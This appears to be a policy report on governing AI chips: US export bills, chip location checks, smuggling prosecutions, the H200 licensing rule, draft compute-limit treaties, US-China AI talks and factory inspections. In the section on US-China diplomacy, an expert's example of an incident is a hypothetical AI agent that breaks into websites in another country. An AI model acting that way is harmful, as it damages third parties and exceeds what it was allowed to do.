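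The March version had cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) describes a voice vote. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) then estimated that the costs to private companies would stay below the threshold in the federal law on mandates. It assumed that Commerce might use on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, so the estimate does not mean that tracking every chip would be cheap.

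By November the Senate's defence bill contained the Chip Security Act and two companion measures, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported. Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent the negotiators needed, approved all three on 3 December. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little, though the final wording was not yet public when the news broke on 4 December. The defence bill has become law in some form every year for half a century, but at the time of writing no final vote or signature had been reported.

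One companion measure, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress more oversight of chip exports and, in the form Eastland describes, block sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. An amendment adopted in committee in January had set the ban at two years, according to Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026). Another companion measure, the Match Act, covers the machines that make chips. US officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and the administration would then impose controls on foreign toolmakers even if their governments had not agreed. Late changes to the bill would let those firms keep servicing restricted machines in China with American permission.

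A fourth bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers a share of the fines collected from companies they report for export violations. It is not among the three measures in the reported deal, but it would be a cheap complement to any of them, because an employee who helps relabel servers knows things that a location check cannot reveal.

### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American trade body for chip companies, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a co-sponsor of the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him tracking was feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026)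 summarizes an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, in which he recalls their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

Nvidia's products support Foster's recollection, which would otherwise be thin evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets a customer monitor chips across its data centres and could indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026, according to Eastland, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to adopt the software. Neoclouds are younger companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

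Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software makes it hard to argue that no chip company can report where its products are, but the reports might not be reliable if a smuggler tried to evade them. The software is designed for customers who want to manage their own equipment, and Nvidia has not explained whether it could prevent smuggling. A smuggler might not run it, or might feed it false data. If Nvidia knows that a particular chip should be reporting and it isn't, that is a reason to ask why, though the chip may just be broken, in storage or switched off.

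The association's objection is therefore reasonable as a warning against treating pings as proof, but much weaker as an objection to the Act, because Commerce can require only techniques that were feasible when the Act passed and can fall back on audits if pings prove unreliable. The bill's flexibility addresses the engineers' concerns but leaves open how much verification will actually happen.

Foster regards it as a beginning. In 2027 he plans to introduce a stricter bill that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. The licence would be checked before a chip could connect to other chips.

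### What smugglers have done

The criminal cases offer a rough test of the Act's options. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants, including a company co-founder, used a firm in South-East Asia as the buyer on paper. That firm bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, some of which went on to China. The Washington Examiner's editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds the allegation that members of the scheme used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them to dummy servers in a warehouse.

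One method the Act allows is an audit, which the dummies were meant to defeat. A company declaration would have relied on the honesty of insiders, and the accused are insiders of an American company. A signed ping would have been harder to fake, because a dummy contains no working key and a chip in China would answer too slowly. If the allegations are true, the methods in the bill differ greatly in effectiveness, and Commerce's choice among them matters more than the vote in Congress.

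Other cases are smaller. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips using false shipping papers. The wider network had relabelled the chips with the name of a fake company. In March 2026 the department charged two Americans and a Chinese national with plotting to send China what the Washington Examiner describes as 600 chips worth $170 million. That is more than $280,000 each, about eleven times the price Burga assumes for an H100, so the 600 were probably whole servers. If each server held eight chips, the total would be about 4,800 chips.

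Restricted chips can also reach China through a data-centre company that buys them openly. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm and major Nvidia customer, was already accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China when, in October 2026, the New York Times published an American intelligence assessment of one of its former executives. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe how the ensuing scandal over her relationship with Nvidia's chief executive led to the push for stricter controls. The Chinese foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded. Even if true, they would not show how many chips went where.

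Prosecutions can't establish the total, because they cover only the smugglers who got caught. The most careful public estimate is still the one Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published at CNAS in 2025. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. At Burga's price of $25,000 a chip, the median would be worth $3.5 billion. The range is so wide partly because records are lacking, and this makes the Act hard to evaluate. If nobody knows within a factor of ten how many chips were smuggled before the rule, it will be difficult to show that the number fell afterwards.

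### What the H200 rule tests

Smugglers evade export controls, but the American government can also let chips go to China openly. In January 2026 it did so for the H200, an improved version of the H100, on conditions that include an independent laboratory test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has officials review licence applications case by case, instead of presuming that they will refuse them. The change applies to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores about 15,800.

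To qualify, an exporter must certify that:

- sales to China will delay no order from an American customer and take no foundry capacity from American users;
- the computing power sent to China and Macau is at most half of what the exporter has shipped for use in the United States in the same product, so that a million H200s sold at home would allow up to 500,000 for China;
- the chips are not for military or weapons use, and the buyer has described how it screens its own customers and secures its building;
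- a qualified laboratory will review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It picks a representative sample from each batch and measures processing performance, bandwidth to memory and to other chips, and memory capacity. BIS can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips meant for China must first go through the United States for testing. The government also collects a 25% fee on the sales, as JD Supra notes.

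This is third-party certification, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in a single rule that took effect on publication. Certification normally assures a buyer that a product is at least as good as the seller claims, but here the laboratory confirms that the chip is no better than the exporter declared. The BIS press release described the testing as covering "performance and security", although the rule's criteria cover only performance. No laboratory has to examine the firmware, try to extract a key or check whether the chip can report its location, so a chip could pass every required test and still be useless for verification once it is in China.

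After delivery, oversight depends on the exporter's paperwork, most of which comes from the Chinese buyer. The exporter must list any intended cloud users located in or controlled from eight places, including China and Russia. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to transfer models trained on the chips to users it hasn't disclosed. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but a US rule cannot give its inspectors the right to enter a data centre in China.

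Demand was another difficulty, because conditions on sales have no effect if there are no sales. When the rule came out, Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cited a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200. According to Eastland, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China by its earnings call in November, though it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. Eastland gives no reason for the halt, so it can't be attributed to the conditions alone.

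### Chips beyond the reach of the rules

The United States makes no export decision about a Chinese chip that is made in a Chinese factory and sold to a Chinese company. How much this matters depends on how many such chips there are. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's maximum, and the 2026 figure is only a plan.

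Even if Huawei met the plan, a year's output of 600,000 chips would equal only about 3% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, and each 910C is somewhat less powerful than an H100. At least on those figures, American leverage was considerable. But 600,000 chips would be ample for several very large training clusters, and if one such cluster is enough for a particular dangerous use, a control meant to prevent that use fails. Refusing to sell also gives Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, which then has more money to expand. The Match Act is meant to limit that expansion by restricting chipmaking machines. It depends on Dutch and Japanese companies, so even the strongest national rule requires either cooperation from other governments or coercion of their firms.

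The main requirement also doesn't cover chips already abroad unless someone re-exports or transfers them. A chip that has stayed in the same foreign data centre under the same owner since 2024 therefore doesn't need a mechanism. Commerce could still check its location and add it to the record, and Nvidia could offer the owner new software, but the requirement would not oblige the owner to install it. The FlexHEG researchers assume that chips stay useful at the frontier for 2.7 to 3.9 years. On that assumption, if the final rule arrived in December 2027, chips exported just before it would remain important until between late 2030 and late 2031.

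Remote access does not require moving chips, so a location check cannot detect a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia or the United States. The Chip Security Act's exemption for chips on American soil widens this gap. In a separate effort to address it, the Commerce Department issued a rule in November 2026 that, according to Eastland, was a first step towards blocking Chinese firms from clusters that could train advanced AI models. The AI Overwatch Act contains further provisions on overseas data centres, some of which the White House added, according to The Korea Times. Such rules depend on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, and a customer can hide behind a shell company as easily as a chip buyer can.

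### Rules without reciprocity

None of these measures requires the United States to disclose anything. The Commerce Department could learn where American chips are in Malaysia, Germany or the Gulf, but those governments would learn nothing about the much larger clusters in Texas or Virginia. That is not a problem for a government worried only about smuggling. But a rival asked to limit its own AI training would want evidence that American companies were limiting theirs, and an export rule cannot provide it.

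Host countries may also resist. Under the June text, Commerce must allow "novel or flexible approaches" where a country's privacy or data-localisation laws conflict with the checks. If a host government forbids its data centres to send location data to an American server, Commerce may have to choose between weaker checks and lost sales. A friendly state might agree to a compromise, but one that wanted to attract smugglers' business would have no reason to.

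A national rule can also change when the politics behind it change. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American customers priority in buying advanced chips. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. By December 2026, after the Megaspeed scandal and an election that the Democrats won, Congress was close to banning the next generation of chips. A foreign company planning a data centre for 2029 could not sensibly assume that any of these positions would last, and neither could a government deciding whether to restrain its own industry in return.

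China sets its own conditions. Under its Cybersecurity Review Measures, operators of critical infrastructure must apply for a security review before buying network products that may affect national security. In May 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China found that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed such a review and told these operators to stop buying them. The pressure on AI chips has been less formal. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data-centre projects to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones or cancel their orders. These measures regulate the buyer and don't set a published technical standard that a foreign chip could meet by passing a test. Guidance of this kind can also change without notice.

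The United States is introducing a similar restriction on its own government's purchases. The National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips* describes a rule proposed in February 2026 that would bar federal agencies from buying electronics containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, or from other companies tied to the Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean governments. Congress justified the underlying law by citing the danger of hardware backdoors and malicious firmware. China has also alleged that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors. Each government thus treats the other country's chips as a security risk because of their origin, regardless of what laboratory tests might find.

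This makes it harder to reach a common standard through separate national rules. A location mechanism that makes a chip easier to export from the United States may also lead Chinese officials to reject the chip. Countries that buy from both sides could end up with some data centres that report to American servers and others that report to nobody outside China. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could then rent from the second group.

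### The case for starting alone

Even so, the best argument for national rules is that they can begin soon. The H200 rule took effect on the day it was published, and the Chip Security Act would require working mechanisms within a year. Before a treaty could take effect, states that distrust each other and disagree about which chips may be sold would have to negotiate it. Smuggling continues in the meantime, and every year of uncontrolled exports adds to the stock of chips without mechanisms.

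National rules may also produce technology that a treaty would need. Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool and made it compulsory for some foreign customers a year later, three days before Scott approved the bill. The timing suggests that the prospect of legislation contributed to Nvidia's decision, though the company also faced other pressure. Once thousands of data centres are subject to location checks, engineers will learn how often compliant chips fail to respond, how long repairs take and how people try to evade the checks, all of which negotiators currently have to guess.

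The Act's second stage could be still more useful. Commerce's assessments must estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale", each protective method's effect on performance, and the risk that it adds new vulnerabilities. The FlexHEG researchers found it hard to estimate the cost of compromising each additional chip. If Commerce published its findings, they could inform a certification standard designed to address state attackers. The reports to Congress must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, and the most useful numbers might end up there.

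Only some of this learning would carry over to a treaty. The first stage requires no new hardware for location checks, so it creates little demand for the tamper-resistant chips that would take longest to develop. Only the US government needs to trust its "trusted" server, whereas a treaty between rivals would need a server, or some other arrangement, that both sides accepted. Years of American practice might make that harder to agree on if other states came to see location checks as a tool of American export policy. Commerce could reduce this risk at little cost by publishing the protocol and letting foreign laboratories test it from the start.

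## What would a binding international agreement add?

A treaty could provide the reciprocity that national export rules lack, because states that join one accept conditions on themselves. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such agreements, but no government has adopted one. Ansari describes international proposals for governing compute as conceptual or in early negotiation.

### What a treaty could do that a market rule cannot

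A market-access rule applies to sellers, whereas a treaty can bind states, including those that make and use their own chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), offer the most detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit that regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, each party would forbid training runs above a fixed size and agree not to carry them out itself, so the ban would cover a defence ministry as well as a company.

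The duties would be reciprocal, so the United States would have to declare its clusters in Texas on the same terms as China declared its own. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, every party would give an international technical body a register of its chip clusters above a small size, with their locations and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within one country, would require 14 days' notice and the body's approval.

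A treaty can give inspectors the right to enter buildings abroad. The MIRI draft suggests that inspection teams should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. Before a medium-sized training run, inspectors representing the US and China would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either country's inspector could therefore hold up a training run in the other country.

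A treaty can also commit its members to a common policy towards non-members, for instance on selling them the chipmaking machines that Dutch and Japanese companies produce.

A treaty would still need national laws to pass its obligations on to companies. The US passed an implementing act for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, and amended the Clean Air Act to implement the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances. For a treaty on chips, the Commerce Department's export rules could become part of the US implementation.

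### The drafts and their thresholds

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would halt training above a limit. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a milder arrangement modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Governments would regulate their own AI developers, an international agency would check that regulation against common standards, and a Secure Chips Agreement would keep advanced chips from states that failed the check.

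*A Narrow Path* proposes a first phase of national laws and institutions, which it says could prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The next phase would add international institutions, so that rivalry between states doesn't undo the national measures. An earlier text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drafts a worldwide moratorium on training above a set amount of compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews such proposals and recommends a conditional treaty that sets requirements for development above a compute threshold.

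The numbers in the three proposals that give the clearest comparison are far apart.

| Operations used in training | Source | What happens above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Developers need approval and accept monitoring |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of models made before the treaty |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban on new training runs |
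| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Closer scrutiny; an example of an initial ceiling |
| 10^26 | Belfield | Reporting and independent testing under national rules |

The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest, and the total ban starts at a hundredth of Belfield's reporting threshold. The thresholds differ mostly because the proposals have different aims. Belfield wants to regulate only the few companies that train the largest models, each of them once or twice a year. When he wrote in September 2024, 10^26 operations was more than any training run had used, and he expected the threshold to rise over time.

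Scher and colleagues want to stop well before a danger point that nobody can locate, so they set their limit on training below the computing power used for the leading models of the time. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times the computing power they would allow. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were over the limit. People could keep using these models, but a separate limit of 10^23 operations on further training would prevent anyone from improving them much that way.

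Scher and colleagues also expect that their limits might have to fall. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a limit meant to hold capability constant would have to fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. By then a developer could use 10^22 operations, the amount at which their monitoring starts, to match a model trained today with 10^24. The draft therefore restricts some AI research as well as training, and the restriction on research is probably its most controversial feature.

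Limits on training also have to fit limits on hardware. The MIRI draft would require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations and two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore cross the first threshold but would find it impractical to break the ban.

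*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions a much higher cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100s. Running at half speed, a cluster of that size would reach the paper's example training limit of 10^25 operations in a little over two days. A cluster a tenth as large would fall below the threshold and still reach the limit in about three weeks. The paper takes both figures from other regulatory proposals as illustrations, but if negotiators adopted them together, many unmonitored clusters would be able to exceed the training limit.

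### What chipmakers would have to do

Article VI of the MIRI draft would put chip production under international monitoring, from the fabrication of processors and high-bandwidth memory to the assembly of servers. The technical body would track each new AI chip until it was installed in a declared cluster. A plant that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Nobody in a member state could sell the chips, or the equipment for making them, without authorisation. The draft leaves the factory procedures to an annex.

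The pause-button proposal includes changes to the chips themselves, such as caps on the number of operations, operating licences that work offline, and limits on which chips can work together. It also includes production quotas and a global registry. Belfield would add requirements in stages. Manufacturers would first give each advanced chip a unique identifier and enter it in a registry. Governments would then add a chain of custody and random audits, and chips would need new hardware features only after that.

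Ansari objects that international proposals, including Belfield's and the pause button, depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough for governance. This is a serious problem for the pause button's operation caps but a smaller one for a registry. The MIRI draft avoids much of the problem by assuming that present chips are insecure and putting inspectors on site. It suggests that remote monitoring might replace some of the on-site inspection after a few years of development.

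Monitoring is more practical because the industry is concentrated in a few companies and plants. According to the commentary on the website If Anyone Builds It, which publishes a version of the MIRI treaty, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and probably makes the generation most AI chips use in only two or three plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print such chips. According to Belfield, many steps in making AI chips have between one and three manufacturers, while each sensitive item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59.

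Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it could not easily join a treaty alongside China, which claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the US and the agency. A similar agreement could cover chip plants, but Taiwan would find it harder to accept if some inspectors came from China, since they would be entering the island's most valuable factories.

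### Who would decide

The governing council in the MIRI draft would initially have two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to every new policy, and either could veto a decision of the technical body. They could invite other states to take part in discussions or to join the council later.

This reflects who leads in AI, and two governments can act faster than 190. But they would stop updating the treaty whenever they fell out. Everyone else would live under limits that Washington and Beijing could change without them, which would be hard for countries such as India or France to accept.

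Belfield's International AI Agency would have a broader base, growing out of the existing network of government AI safety institutes, and would share the benefits of AI as well as check compliance. Its checks on national regulation would resemble the certification of jurisdictions that Trager and colleagues proposed. But Belfield pairs the agency with a large frontier AI project run by the US and its allies, and leaves agreements with adversaries to that project's last phase. China would have little reason to accept inspections from an agency whose leading members were building the most advanced AI without it.

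### Non-parties and the reason to join

Belfield and the MIRI researchers both use access to chips as the main incentive to join. Under the MIRI draft, members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, while non-members could buy neither chips nor chipmaking equipment. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the treaty's ban against non-members, which might start with sanctions, but would not have to enforce it themselves.

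The commentary at If Anyone Builds It notes that states outside the agreement could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor the work. Members could withdraw this access too, to put more pressure on a state to join. LawAI, a research institute, describes a softer bargain in which members would also share the benefits of safe AI with states that would otherwise miss out.

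For a country without a chip industry, this is a strong incentive, since the treaty would cover nearly every supplier. It is much weaker for China. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was unsure whether China would accept the H200 even if the US allowed its sale. The same article quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that American chipmakers could permanently lose the Chinese market as domestic alternatives improved. He was speaking to a Chinese state newspaper, which would welcome that view, but Huawei's production plans and Beijing's orders to state-funded data centres also support it.

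Chipmaking equipment would be a better offer to China, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, but the MIRI draft doesn't promise it. Sales of equipment between members would need the council's unanimous approval, so the US could block every sale to China. The draft is stricter about equipment because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can make them for much longer, and a state might join the treaty, build up an industry and then leave. China would therefore open its factories to monitoring and get easier access mainly to foreign chips, which it is trying to do without.

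China would gain mainly from American restraint. President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the US was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". A treaty that stopped both countries would keep that lead from growing, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. Access to chips might therefore persuade most smaller countries to join, but the US and China would need another reason, such as fear of the technology or of each other.

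The NPT gives some idea of how far such incentives go. It promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology and has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left. These four exceptions did not make the treaty useless. In MIRI's view, however, a single state that built a superintelligence would defeat a chip treaty, so incentives that worked on nearly every state would still be insufficient. Belfield's proposal aims to slow the spread of dangerous AI, and by that standard a record like the NPT's would be a success.

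### The case against a treaty

The most immediate objection to a binding agreement is that it would intrude on national sovereignty. Under the MIRI draft, a developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data before a medium-sized training run. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, but they could still remember what they had read. Scher and colleagues respond by citing precedents. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. The draft would also let owners keep their chips and let the US and China keep their vetoes.

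These precedents are good evidence that rivals will let each other's inspectors into sensitive places, but weaker evidence that companies would show code worth billions of dollars to people who might work for a competitor's government. The draft acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. A treaty that limited inspections to counting chips and checking their use would avoid most of this problem, but inspectors could not then check for new algorithms, as the MIRI plan requires.

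A treaty would also take time. The START negotiations lasted nine years, with interruptions, and the treaty took effect three years after it was signed. In the US, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year, a limit chosen at the start of a twelve-year process would be about 500,000 times too high by the end. The trend probably won't hold for that long, but even after three years the limit would be 27 times too high.

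Governments could start with matching national laws or a joint political commitment, neither of which requires treaty ratification. In December 2025 the US signed a pact on AI supply chains, known as Pax Silica, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to Ahram Online's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China* (2025). A similar group could agree on a common chip registry or refuse sales to the same buyers.

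Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building and adding stricter duties later. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, which allowed states to agree to ban the rest.

A new government can drop an informal agreement more easily than a binding one. Informal agreements also do less to secure rights of entry, because inspectors need legal authority in the host country and a political promise does not provide it. Pax Silica is an agreement among partners worried about China, so it offers no model for inspections between rivals. Informal agreements are a sensible way to start registries and notifications, but they are probably not enough for the inspections that a limit on training would need.

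The drafts try to address another possible objection, that a treaty would freeze the rules while the technology moved on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes regular reviews by experts, who would lower the threshold when tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less computing power. It cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update its threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

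In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the limits on training and cluster size immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either Washington or Beijing could end it. A deeper change in the technology would be harder to handle. Belfield says his plan would be much less compelling if developers could spread training over many distant sites or no longer needed so much computing power.

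The hardest objection is that a treaty may reward states that cheat. Scher and colleagues calculate that a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and they are unsure whether the authorities could find a site that size. The same site would need more than three years to reach 10^26 operations, so a higher limit is easier to police, although it allows more powerful models.

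They reply that a secret project needs people as well as chips. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so intelligence services could watch for unusual recruitment, and whistleblowers could report it. Without a treaty, a rival would not need to hide anything. That argument is more persuasive to the country that is behind, because the leader gives up more by stopping. They estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American president would therefore want good evidence that China had stopped too, which a treaty with weak inspection would not provide.

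### Where diplomacy stands

The publicly reported agenda of the US-China talks on AI includes incidents, the testing of AI models and human control, but neither inspection of chips or data centres nor limits on computing power.

A global agreement looks even more distant. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported in November 2025 that President Xi was promoting a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai, while the US rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, however, the two governments agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested at the time that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

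The next summit, in Washington in September, added a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, not only for the systems that MIRI fears. He told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes" and, on sharing technology with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A treaty with inspections would require him to slow AI development and open up US technology.

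Even the incident channel first needs domestic reporting rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each country would need to make its main AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into websites in the other country. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

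Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Comparing test methods could eventually help them agree on which models are dangerous, and any treaty threshold depends on that question. Sharing methods would not require either side to count its chips or admit inspectors.

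Six days later, the Commerce Department announced the rule on overseas data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, companies with headquarters outside the US now need licences to ship certain advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

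After that meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He added that the US would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The dispute over chips remained unresolved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

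## How would chips be inspected where they are made?

A treaty that limits computing power needs a reliable count of AI chips, and chips are easiest to count before they leave the factory. Inspecting them there is also the best chance to find a flaw that someone has built into a whole production run, because the chips are still together and nobody depends on them yet.

### Why start at the factory

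Inspectors would have few factories to visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate new cutting-edge AI chips. By contrast, the world has tens of thousands of data centres. Probably only a small fraction of them house AI chips, but someone would have to identify those before they could be inspected.

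A few companies dominate the production of advanced AI chips. ASML has a monopoly on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and TSMC has a 90% share of the most advanced processors. TSMC also dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that joins a processor to its high-bandwidth memory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, no other supplier can match its scale or its yield, the share of units that work. They count only three makers of high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They think there are few enough plants that halting all production would be feasible if monitoring failed.

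Some production lines make both AI chips and smartphone chips. The commentary at If Anyone Builds It argues that inspectors could easily tell the two apart, because current AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. It recommends monitoring memory production, the fabrication of processor dies and every later step up to server assembly.

China is the main exception. Huawei's AI chips now come largely from Chinese plants that work without ASML's EUV machines, so inspectors who followed only those machines and TSMC's output would miss these chips. A treaty would also have to open the Chinese plants to inspectors.

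Researchers have paid less attention to factory inspections than this concentration would suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Six include tracking of chip production, but only three include inspections of fabrication plants. Without inspections, tracking starts from the number of chips the manufacturer reports making.

### Counting the chips and matching the design

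Inspectors would have to check both the number of chips a plant makes and their design, because the plant could build every chip as approved but secretly sell some of them, or account for every chip while all of them contain the same hidden flaw.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting the count with the plant's floor area and number of lithography machines, which together limit how many chips it could produce. But a plant that could make a million AI chips might spend most of its time on phone processors, so an inspector who knew only this limit couldn't tell whether 100,000 AI chips were missing.

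Inspectors could count more closely by tracking wafers. Each wafer of a given design holds a known number of dies, so the working dies, the failed dies and those still in production should add up to the total. But a plant could hide working dies by reporting them as failed. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large dies and the plant reports that 70% of them work when the true figure is 75%. Three good dies per wafer would disappear from the records, or 30,000 over 10,000 wafers. Inspectors would therefore need to count the failed dies too and witness their destruction.

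Memory deliveries could provide an independent check on a packaging plant's declared output. Every chip of a given model needs a fixed number of memory stacks, so if the memory makers delivered enough for 100,000 chips and the plant declared 90,000, somebody would have to explain the difference. Scher and Thiergart write that employee interviews and whistleblowers could also help verify claims about chip production, and falsifying a scrap record would probably require several people to cooperate.

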